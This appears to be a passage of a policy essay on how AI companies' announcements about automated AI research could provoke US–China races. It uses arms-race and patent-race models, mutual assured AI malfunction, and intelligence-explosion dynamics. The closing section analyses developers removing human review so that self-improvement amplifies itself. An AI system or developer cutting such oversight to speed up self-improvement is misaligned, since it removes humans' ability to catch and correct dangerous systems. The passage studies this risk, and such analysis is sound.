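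A foreign government also may not know which audience a sentence was for. A warning about losing to China may be meant to win votes in Congress for export controls, but officials in Beijing will read it too. They will discount it if they take it as lobbying, but if they think it states what the company and its government intend, they may give it more weight than the sales figures around it. They also have to consider that dismissing a true claim could leave their country years behind, whereas an investor who believes a false one loses money.

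### When announcing deters competitors and when it provokes them

Business researchers have studied a similar kind of announcement, the preannouncement, which a firm makes about a product well before it goes on sale. One motive for preannouncing is to discourage competitors.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, explain how an announcement can decide which technology survives when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. If buyers learn that a new technology is coming, some of them wait for it instead of joining the old network, so the new one starts with more customers. This can leave society worse off than if the new technology had not been adopted.

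Rivals have good reason to doubt announced release dates. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined 123 software products that firms announced before release between 1985 and 1995, and Wu and colleagues report that 47% of them arrived more than three months late. Large firms were less likely to be that late. Wu and colleagues argue that firms responding to a competitor are especially likely to miss their dates because they announce in a hurry, sometimes before they have defined the product.

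A late product can still do its rivals some damage. In September 1997, months after the first DVD players went on sale, the American retailer Circuit City announced DIVX, a rival system whose discs locked 48 hours after the first viewing. Circuit City had no players to demonstrate, and none reached shops for nearly a year. Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, found a dip in DVD sales that autumn, generally consistent with buyers waiting to see which format would win. The effect soon passed. By mid-1999, retailers had received at least 1.9 million DVD players and at most 165,000 DIVX players, and Circuit City abandoned DIVX.

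This kind of deterrence depends on customers, so it is less relevant to rivalry between states. An AI start-up might abandon automated research if OpenAI's plans persuaded its investors to wait. The Chinese government does not need customers or venture capital to continue a programme it considers vital, and it cannot leave the competition to make something else.

Announcing can also attract competitors by revealing that an opportunity is good. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models this risk for an established firm facing a possible entrant, where each firm has a private estimate of the market. If the established firm forecasts well and gains little from early publicity, it stays silent even when it plans to build the product, because its silence makes the entrant more pessimistic. If it forecasts well and gains a lot from publicity, it announces truthfully. A poor forecaster that gains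 little from publicity announces products it may never intend to build, to keep the entrant out.

The leading AI companies probably know more than anyone about whether automated research works, so by this reasoning their announcements reveal the most. Their knowledge also gives a rival reason to take them more seriously than an unknown start-up making the same claim. They have still made such announcements repeatedly, which suggests they value the benefits of publicity, such as investment, staff and influence on policy, more than they fear informing competitors.

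How strongly a competitor reacts depends partly on how it interprets the move. *Launch decisions and competitive reactions*, a study of product launches, found that competitors reacted more strongly when they perceived hostility or commitment, and faster when they thought the consequences for them would be serious. A company that wants to deter competitors has to look committed to be believed, but looking committed also strengthens the reaction of any competitor that stays in the race. Framing the announcement as rivalry adds hostility, so it can make an announced target more provocative without making it more credible.

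A rival may respond to an announcement only with another announcement. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, about a quarter of preannouncements were replies to a competitor's announcement or product. When Airbus announced its double-decker A3XX, Boeing answered with a stretched 747, withdrew it in favour of a near-supersonic airliner, and then put that on hold too. Counting these announcements would have given the false impression that Boeing was speeding up.

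### Capability, intention and feasibility

A rival can learn several different things from the same announcement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that an adversary may doubt whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. An announcement can settle one of these doubts, about feasibility, capability or intention, without affecting the others.

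Usage figures mainly indicate capability. Anthropic's 26% is a claim about what Claude was doing in August 2026, and a rival can learn little from it about what the company or the American government would do with a large lead. Targets and investments show what a company intends to build, but even a very large investment shows only that the company believes in the project. Circuit City evidently believed in DIVX, since it had put more than $207 million into it by early 1999, nearly 7% of its assets, but DIVX failed.

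Intentions are harder to judge, partly because the rival may fear someone other than the company making the statement. If an American company announces that it wants to cure diseases, a foreign government may still expect the American military to obtain the company's models. Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Intentions can also change with the people in office, so a sincere promise is better evidence of intentions today than of intentions in 2030.

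News about feasibility may be the most valuable to a competitor, because it applies to the competitor's own work. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a problem that may have no solution. As long as neither reports success, both become more pessimistic. Suppose both start out believing there is a 50% chance that a solution exists, and that each would need two years on average to find it if it does. If neither has succeeded after a year, their estimate falls to 27%, and after two years it falls to 12%. At some point the cost of continuing exceeds the expected reward and they quit. If one firm discloses a solution before then, the other's estimate jumps to 100%.

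In this model, firms disclose early successes to claim the reward for them, and hide later ones in the hope that the competitor will soon give up. Disclosure in the model also gives the competitor the solution. An AI company's announcement usually reveals much less, because it reports that something worked but not how. For instance, Anthropic's redactions left METR's headline finding public. A competitor that reads the finding cannot copy the method, but it has more reason to keep looking for one. This effect should weaken as more companies automate, because a Chinese developer whose own agents run its experiments already knows that this is possible.

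### What intelligence services already know

A government may know all of this before any company announces it. Its intelligence services can study satellite images of data centres, track chip shipments, recruit employees and break into networks. If a service already puts the chance of a near lead at 90%, the weak statement in the earlier example would raise it only to 93%. On this view, the governments that matter learn almost nothing from an announcement, even if the public learns something.

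The objection is convincing for buildings and chips but less so for the research done with them, because satellite images can't show how much of that research a company's models lead. Secret reports can also be wrong, or fail to persuade the leaders who read them. A company's own figure may then confirm what an intelligence service had been reporting for months.

Publication also changes what people can do with information that a government already has. A leader who receives a secret report can decide to do nothing, and few people will ever know there was something to respond to. After a public announcement, the American programme is common knowledge. Generals, ministries and company executives all know about it, know that the leader and the others know, and so on. Those who want a bigger budget can quote the announcement without using classified material, much as the American Enterprise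 Institute cited Eddie Wu's roadmap.

These political demands need not all be for speed. A diplomat can quote a published figure to the other side without exposing a spy, and neither government can easily pretend that the work is not happening. Common knowledge could therefore make talks easier to start and inaction harder to defend. Outsiders will struggle to separate the effect of an announcement from that of earlier intelligence, because intelligence services do not publish what they knew. But if officials cite a company's statement in a budget request, and had asked for less money when they had only secret reports, the publicity probably made a difference.

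## When a rival answers by speeding up

Suppose an announcement convinces a foreign government that the American effort to automate AI research is serious, and that government spends more on its own effort. How much the two countries then raise their spending depends on how strongly each reacts to the other. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson devised the classic model of this process.

### Richardson's equations

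The model has one equation for each country:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, or in this case of effort on automating AI research, which change at rates dx/dt and dy/dt. The reaction terms a and b measure how much each country adds in response to what the other has. The terms m and n, which Richardson called fatigue, measure how much the cost of what a country already has discourages it from adding more. The grievances g and h are whatever drives a country to arm regardless of what its rival has. The two countries settle at a steady level if ab < mn, but can escalate without limit if ab > mn.

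With reaction coefficients a = b = 0.5, fatigue coefficients m = n = 1 and grievances g = h = 1, both countries settle at 2, where reaction (0.5 × 2) plus grievance (1) equals fatigue (1 × 2). If an American announcement raises the rival's grievance h from 1 to 1.5, the rival settles at 2.67 and the United States at 2.33. If the United States stayed at 2, the rival would settle at 2.5.

Changing the reaction terms has a much larger effect. If the grievances stay at 1 but both reaction terms rise from 0.5 to 0.8, both countries settle at 5. If a temporary scare raised effort on both sides, the increase would also take two and a half times as long to fade. Rivalry framing could raise the reaction terms if it led officials in both capitals to treat every advance by the other side as a threat. Exaggeration could also raise them, because a rival that overestimates American effort by 20% behaves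 as if its reaction term were 0.6 instead of 0.5.

More competitors make the process less stable. According to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020), three countries can be unstable together even when each pair is stable. For example, if each country has a fatigue of 1 and a reaction term of 0.6 towards each of the others, any two would settle down, but all three together would escalate without limit. A Chinese AI company that follows both OpenAI and Anthropic is in a contest with at least three competitors.

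The evidence for Richardson's model is weak. He tested it on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the model allows. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as an influential arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Smith concludes that researchers have found only limited evidence of stable equations linking two countries' military spending. India and Pakistan appeared to fit such equations between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down afterwards, around the time both became nuclear powers. Results also depend on which measure of spending researchers use.

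Automated AI research may fit the model even less well than weapons do. The equations assume that extra effort brings constant or declining returns. Smith cites an argument by Brito and Intriligator that a race over technologies with increasing returns can have several resting points, some with much more arming than others. Arms control might then move both countries from a high level to a low one, which is impossible in the original model because it has only one resting point. If AI that does research makes further research easier, as in an intelligence explosion, the AI race could also have several resting points. Richardson himself described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The numbers above are therefore useful for comparing the effects of an announcement, but not as a forecast.

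### Why cautious governments can still race

A government that does stop to think will ask why its rival is arming, but it may struggle to find out. In a security dilemma, one state's effort to make itself safer makes another feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea in the 1970s, partly by observing that weapons bought for defence are usually also useful for attack. AI research is similarly ambiguous, because a system that can improve AI models could improve those used for medicine, cyberattacks or safety testing. Anthropic proposed a large American lead for the sake of safety, but an official in Beijing would see that lead as the danger.

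Jervis analysed the problem as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint. He thought that states raced partly because they did not understand this situation. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that governments can race even when they understand it perfectly, because each has a small doubt about the other.

Suppose 5% of governments would arm no matter what, and each of the others would arm only if it thought the chance of its rival arming was above some threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly from just above 0% to 95%, and a government knows its own but not its rival's. Every government knows there is at least a 5% chance that its rival will arm, so those with thresholds below 5% will arm too. That raises the chance to 10%, which leads those with thresholds below 10% to arm, and so on until every government arms, including the 95% that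 wouldn't have armed if they were sure their rival wouldn't.

An announcement could have little effect or a large one, depending on how many officials already have a low tipping point. If all the governments in the other 95% would arm only if they thought a rival was at least 50% likely to arm, the process would stop at 5%.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk between the two governments can stop the process, even though neither is penalized for lying and neither can enforce a promise. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so each has a reason to claim to be peaceful, and if they all did, the claim would carry no information. But a fairly tough government, one that mainly wants to match whatever its rival does, also has a reason to admit that it is a hawk. The admission makes its rival more likely to arm, but the government no longer has to guess what its rival will do. Peaceful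 governments and the most aggressive ones both say that they are doves. If the most aggressive ones are rare, a dovish message is still good evidence of restraint, and the chance of an arms race can fall from 100% to almost zero.

Real negotiations have a mixed record. In 1913 Germany rejected Winston Churchill's proposal to pause warship building. In 1935 it agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler did not intend to respect the treaties he signed. Baliga and Sjöström's result also does not hold in a prisoner's dilemma, where talk is useless because each side would arm even if it were sure that the other would not. They note that a large perceived advantage from striking first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. An AI company that describes a lead as permanent is describing a similar advantage.

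### Can a company provoke two governments?

AI companies are third parties to the governments whose choices matter most here, and a third party's message can have the opposite effect. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds a provocateur to a game between two countries. The provocateur lives in country A and, as everyone knows, wants its own government to act aggressively and country B to back down. Its only move is to make a public statement before the two governments choose.

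The statement works only if the harm a country suffers from being peaceful while its rival is aggressive is larger than the benefit it gains from being aggressive while its rival is peaceful. In that case, each side's aggression encourages the other's, and the provocateur can start a conflict. If the benefit is larger, aggression tends to deter the other side, and the provocateur has no influence.

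In the dangerous case, the provocateur in country A speaks only when A's leader is a moderate who would normally stay peaceful but would turn aggressive out of fear. Country B knows this, so when the provocateur speaks, B very probably turns aggressive. A's leader expects that and turns aggressive too. Even silence does some damage, because B takes it as a sign that A's leader is not this kind of moderate, and so is more likely to be a committed hawk. Both governments would be better off without the provocateur, even when A's leader is a hawk, because every leader wants the other country to stay peaceful.

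Baliga and Sjöström suggest Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in 2000 as a real example of such a message. An AI company that warns about China resembles the provocateur in some ways. Foreign officials pay attention to its public statements, and it may gain from a tougher policy at home, such as tighter export controls that would weaken its Chinese competitors. Anthropic publicly asked for such controls in May 2026, and it would presumably have liked Chinese companies to respond by slowing down.

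But a company also builds the systems it describes, so its announcement may reveal something true about American capability, and Beijing could have reason to respond even if nobody in Washington did. Anthropic's aims are also less clear than the provocateur's, since it offered only weeks later to slow down if others did. And the provocateur in the main model knows exactly how its own leader leans, while a company can only guess. If it guesses wrong, its provocation can make the other government aggressive while its own stays peaceful. The comparison therefore fits lobbying about China much better than it fits a report on how much code an AI writes.

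### Four possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues combine the prize, the danger and the gap between two states in one model. A state that wins the race to superintelligence safely gets 1, and the loser gets less, down to 0 if the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose C. This has a 15% chance of happening if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. One state still wins if both pause, so a pause in this model means very careful development, not a permanent ban.

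Depending on the numbers, the model has four outcomes:

- **Preemption**: both states race, because the fear of losing outweighs the fear of disaster.
- **Trust**: each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Safe Harmony**: both states pause, because disaster would be too costly.
- **Subversion**: the state in front pauses, while the one behind races to overtake it.

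The table gives the values of C, calculated from the model's formulas, that lead to each of the first three outcomes when the two states are level. The first row assumes that the winner takes everything and that the more capable state is very likely to win. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, result fairly predictable | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
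| Result less predictable | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk, not 15% | C below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | Above 5.2 |

Comparing the first two rows, Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. If two governments think a disaster would be 1.2 times as bad as a safe win would be good, they can trust each other to pause while the result is less predictable, but both race once it becomes more predictable. A progress report that removes doubts about automated research could move them from pausing to racing.

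However, one of the two states always succeeds in the model, so the uncertainty is about which one wins rather than whether superintelligence is feasible. With more uncertainty, luck matters more and cutting corners gains less. An announcement that makes superintelligence look feasible without making the winner easier to predict might therefore not have this effect. It could still encourage racing for a different reason, since few governments would spend heavily on a race that nobody could win.

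The 15% figure is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one with more than 2,700 respondents, of whom between 38% and 51% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Their model also uses this figure to set how much speed a state gains by racing, so a lower risk brings a smaller gain, though in practice the riskiest shortcut may not be the fastest. In the model, a 5% risk therefore makes a mutual pause harder to reach but makes a state quicker to pause while its rival is still racing.

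Subversion appears once one state is ahead. Suppose the state in front would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike, and C is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. If the rival races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, which is worth the risk with these numbers. A leader that announces both a large lead and a decision to slow down could therefore encourage its rival to speed up, unless the rival fears an accident as much as the leader does.

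### When a rival gives up

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the only downside to racing is the risk of disaster, so a state that is far behind can keep racing without spending anything. Real research costs money, and economists who study patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery wins the rights to it, find that firms often try less hard when they fall behind.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in some conditions even a tiny head start makes everyone else drop out. The outcome depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog the leader, for example by finding a better method instead of repeating every step. Harris and Vickers found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty*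 (1987), they found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows.

Experiments with people show a similar pattern. Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of players invest in a simulated patent race from different starting positions. Players who were level invested the most, followed by leaders and then those who were behind. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, extends the pattern to states with a model of weapons research. In the model, countries spend the most when they are level, and both spend more when the one behind catches up.

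This research suggests that announcing a small lead is more likely to speed up a rival than announcing a huge one. Companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate their lead, since a rival that believes it has already lost may stop trying. But exaggerating is risky against a state, which cannot leave the competition as a firm can. Koubi (1999) points out in *Military Technology Races* that the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s might have greatly reduced the value of Soviet nuclear weapons if it had succeeded. A government that thinks an American AI system could do the same to its own weapons has to respond somehow, even if it cannot win the race.

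### Copying and sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up through its own research may try to copy the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country could keep a lead large enough to dominate others, partly because AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing their models. They rate the companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would protect against the most capable states. Distillation would also let a rival train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model without stealing it.

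Thieves can learn from an announcement which company's research is worth stealing. But copying can also make racing less attractive, because a government that expects to obtain the leader's results within months has less reason to fund every discovery itself. Copying could instead intensify the race if it brings a discouraged rival close enough to the leader to compete again. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players invested more after a round in which knowledge had spilled over from one player to the other.

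A rival might instead try to stop the leader. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. They name three situations in which a country could race without a serious risk of attack: its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, the project is secret, or its rivals believe they can still win. A public announcement removes the secrecy and helps rivals understand what is at stake. The country is then protected only if its rivals believe they can still win, and rivals who believe that are likely to race.

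Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed deterrence through the threat of sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, each state would expect others to disable any project aimed at superintelligence, so none would start one. Sabotage could begin secretly and escalate to open cyberattacks, with missiles as a last resort.

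Such a threat could slow both sides down, and an announcement would then invite an attack instead of starting a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat might buy time for safety work, but they see two weaknesses. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers train powerful systems without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. And as companies improve their defences against hackers and spies, missiles might become the only effective threat, so a government that wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system could start a war.

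Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and neither the United States nor China would lightly bomb a nuclear power for training software. But they consider an attack more likely if it became evident that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A credible company report that its models were rapidly improving themselves would be evidence of this.

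### The conditions for escalation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that races persuades its rival that it has to race too. They reject the assumption, often made by people who want the United States to race, that China will race regardless. In 2025, they thought no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still considered it far from clear that the United States and China were racing, but warned that China might feel compelled to start if the idea of a race took hold.

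Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a simple game to argue that racing is against a country's own interests. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. With these values, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

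These numbers do not make restraint the better choice, however. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It therefore never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the order of the values matters more than their exact size, and they allow that the dangers could be worse than the table implies. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 2.5 instead of 3, restraint would be the better choice for a country that thought its rival more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Otherwise their case for restraint depends on whether restraint by one country makes the other less likely to race.

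An announcement matters most to a rival that hasn't decided whether to race, and least to one that would race anyway or considers superintelligence a fantasy. To respond by speeding up, the rival must also be close enough to catch up, or have some hope of leapfrogging. It must think that falling behind would be lasting and dangerous, and see no easier answer in copying, sabotage or talks. Its response becomes a spiral only if the United States reacts in turn. In Richardson's model, if the rival's grievance rises and the United States doesn't respond, the rival's effort increases once and then levels off.

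By these standards, the target dates OpenAI announced in October 2025 were only mildly provocative. They made automated research look more feasible, but OpenAI named no rival and did not claim a lasting lead. Anthropic's statements of May and June 2026 were more provocative because together they suggested that the United States would soon have a lasting lead. However, the June warning about losing control also gave Beijing a reason to hold back.

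Even a government that met every condition would need the means to respond. Richardson's equations don't include a budget limit, but automated researchers need advanced chips. A country already using every chip it could buy or make could shift some to AI research from other work, but it could not speed up much more until it had new ones.

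## How race pressure could bring self-improvement before it is safe

A country that cannot get more chips can still speed up its AI research by using fewer of its chips for safety work, or by testing each new model for less time. A race could therefore lead to self-improvement before it is safe, even if total spending stayed the same. Several mathematical models of races estimate how much safety competitors would give up, and their results differ on whether the danger rises or falls when competitors know more about each other.

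### How much safety the leader gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

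A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes the other winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader chooses a safety level s. The team behind can win only by setting its own safety below s − lead, so its chance of success would be just under that. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile if

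s − lead > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead / e

The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the other team to overtake:

leader's safety = min(1, lead / e)

If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Choosing 0.6 would be safer, but the other team could then win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which it prefers to the 0.3 it would expect from letting the leader win. Raising e to 1 cuts the leader's safety level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, although neither team's capability has changed.

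The team behind loses in both cases, but its willingness to take risks still makes the leader less careful. Rivalry framing could have this effect if it persuaded a government that losing would be intolerable. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, and with e at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe. This supports Anthropic's case for a large American lead, as long as making that case does not raise enmity in Beijing by more than the lead grows.

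### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill usually decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
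|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, may already be ahead, and cutting safety would then only make its AI more dangerous. In these three examples, that possibility is enough to keep both teams completely safe, but if e and μ were both 1, the risk would be 50%.

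A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it seldom wins and so seldom faces the consequences. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which even a very capable winner has to skimp on safety. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams when μ is high, so publicity usually increases the danger. In the last row, where enmity and μ are both low, publicity reduces the danger, because many teams are weak enough to take large risks if they know only their own capability.

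Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to a state in which teams don't know their own capability. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. News that automated research works could end this ignorance, because a competitor would learn something about its own prospects. In the table, the competitor would move from knowing nobody's capability to knowing its own, and the risk would rise in every row.

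An announcement that attracts new competitors could add to the danger. When capabilities are public, with e at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. Ding cited a result in which extra competitors can make a race safer, but it holds only when each team knows just its own capability.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more information when capability and enmity are low, and guard it otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for an agreement. Their model can't capture this effect, because each team chooses its safety level once and never sees how the others respond.

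### When competitors can see each other stop

Some AI executives say they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask what makes such coordination difficult.

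In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop permanently. Development can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology would not advance any further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will have nothing to gain by continuing alone.

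Perfect openness makes the race end, but it may still end at a dangerous point. In one of their examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after 1.9 units of development, but two competing firms could continue to about 3.5. Under their formulas, the chance of disaster along the way is 44% in the first case and 78% in the second.

If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival's work still endangers both. If the news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, but there are still others in which both firms stop.

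Faster news doesn't always help if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In another example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing until disaster, but each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes three units of time on average, both can still agree to stop immediately. If it takes one unit, neither ever stops, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. At half a unit, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that goes first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, even if a larger one would help.

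### When competitors can slow down and speed up

Real companies can slow down for a while and then resume. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can each change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' full speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced system gets ahead of it. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing only as fast as safety research allows.

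Suppose safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed, a firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed, and its rival's development reduces them at rate β. In the simplest version, the risk, measured as the rate of disaster per unit of time, is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. Pacing can't last if the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium if the risk is above (1 − g)α. Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The table gives the ranges when α is 2 and β is 1.

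| Speed of safety research | Racing only | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of full speed | Below 0.75 | 0.75 to 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
| 50% of full speed | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 90% of full speed | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

At low risk, both firms earn more by racing. At medium risk, they face something like the trust dilemma. Both would earn more by pacing, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival that keeps racing. At high risk, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the advantage it loses.

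Faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk. Pacing would also be easier if the firms cared about harm to other people, but in the model they consider only their own lost profits.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's rival sees its latest technology only after a delay, much as AI companies use models internally before releasing them. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lasting lead. At low risk, firms can't sustain pacing even without a delay. In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With safety research at half of full speed and the discount rate from one of the paper's examples, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of 0.2 units of time when the risk is 0.7, and 0.6 when it is 0.9. When the risk is above 1, firms can sustain pacing however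 long the delay.

### Why the models disagree about openness

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what competitors learn and how they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns its position and makes a single choice. If it learns that the race is close, it has a reason to cut safety, and it cannot later reward a rival for being careful. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that questions of observing and coordinating with a rival do not arise in such a static race. In their own models, competitors choose repeatedly, so a firm that slows down can hope its rival will notice and slow down too.

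Both effects could be real. A single progress figure mainly shows how far along a company is. A series of comparable figures also shows how fast it is moving, which a rival needs to know before it can match the company's restraint. But openness about speed supports pacing only if the company is actually pacing itself. Rivals learned something useful from METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up, but it gave them no reason to expect restraint. Until companies agree on a pace, the pessimistic model probably better predicts the effect of a progress report.

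Real competitors also know some things about each other, but not everything. Armstrong and colleagues suggested adding this uncertainty to their model. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

### What changes when AI does the research

None of these models includes technology that speeds up its own development, as automated research could. Such acceleration would leave rivals less time to respond. Suppose a government's information about an American company is six months old. If the company's capability doubles every year, the government underestimates it by a factor of 1.4. If it doubles every three months, the factor is 4. A secret head start would grow in the same way, so competitors would probably need to learn about each other's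 progress much sooner for pacing to keep working.

A lead that widened as research accelerated would also be more valuable, so losing would hurt more. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this raises enmity and lowers safety. Once the lead had widened, the leader could be careful again without losing it. The most dangerous time may therefore be just before the acceleration, when competitors are still close but each believes that whoever accelerates first will soon be too far ahead to catch.

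Safety research may not keep up with capability research. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. It is much harder to check whether a powerful model will behave well in an untested situation. In the table above, a risk of 0.6 is high enough to make pacing possible if safety research moves at 50% of the speed of capability research, but not if it falls to 25%. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

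Cunningham and colleagues estimated that automated research was not yet accelerating by itself. They assumed that Anthropic's staff became four times as productive while Claude gained 16 points on a capability index. For research to accelerate by itself, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive. That gap could close quickly, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

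The acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training depends equally on two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training only 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to it could make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a brief acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. It could still last long enough to open a lead that frightened a rival.

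Race pressure affects the speed of research more easily than it affects whether progress amplifies itself. The reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* is

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity that better AI could bring if nothing limited it, χ is the share of that gain left after testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Improvements amplify each other if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, extra money and staff make research faster but leave R unchanged.

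Removing checks could raise R above 1. If a is 3 and σ is 2, R is 0.75 when half the potential gain gets through and 1.2 when 80% does. A developer that blamed human reviewers for the lost gain would have a reason to remove them, and the pressure to do so would be greatest when a rival was close. The developer might be mistaken, because unreviewed work can fail later and efficient reviewers may cause little delay. But if R did rise above 1, the developer would have started a self-amplifying process by giving up some of its ability to oversee it.

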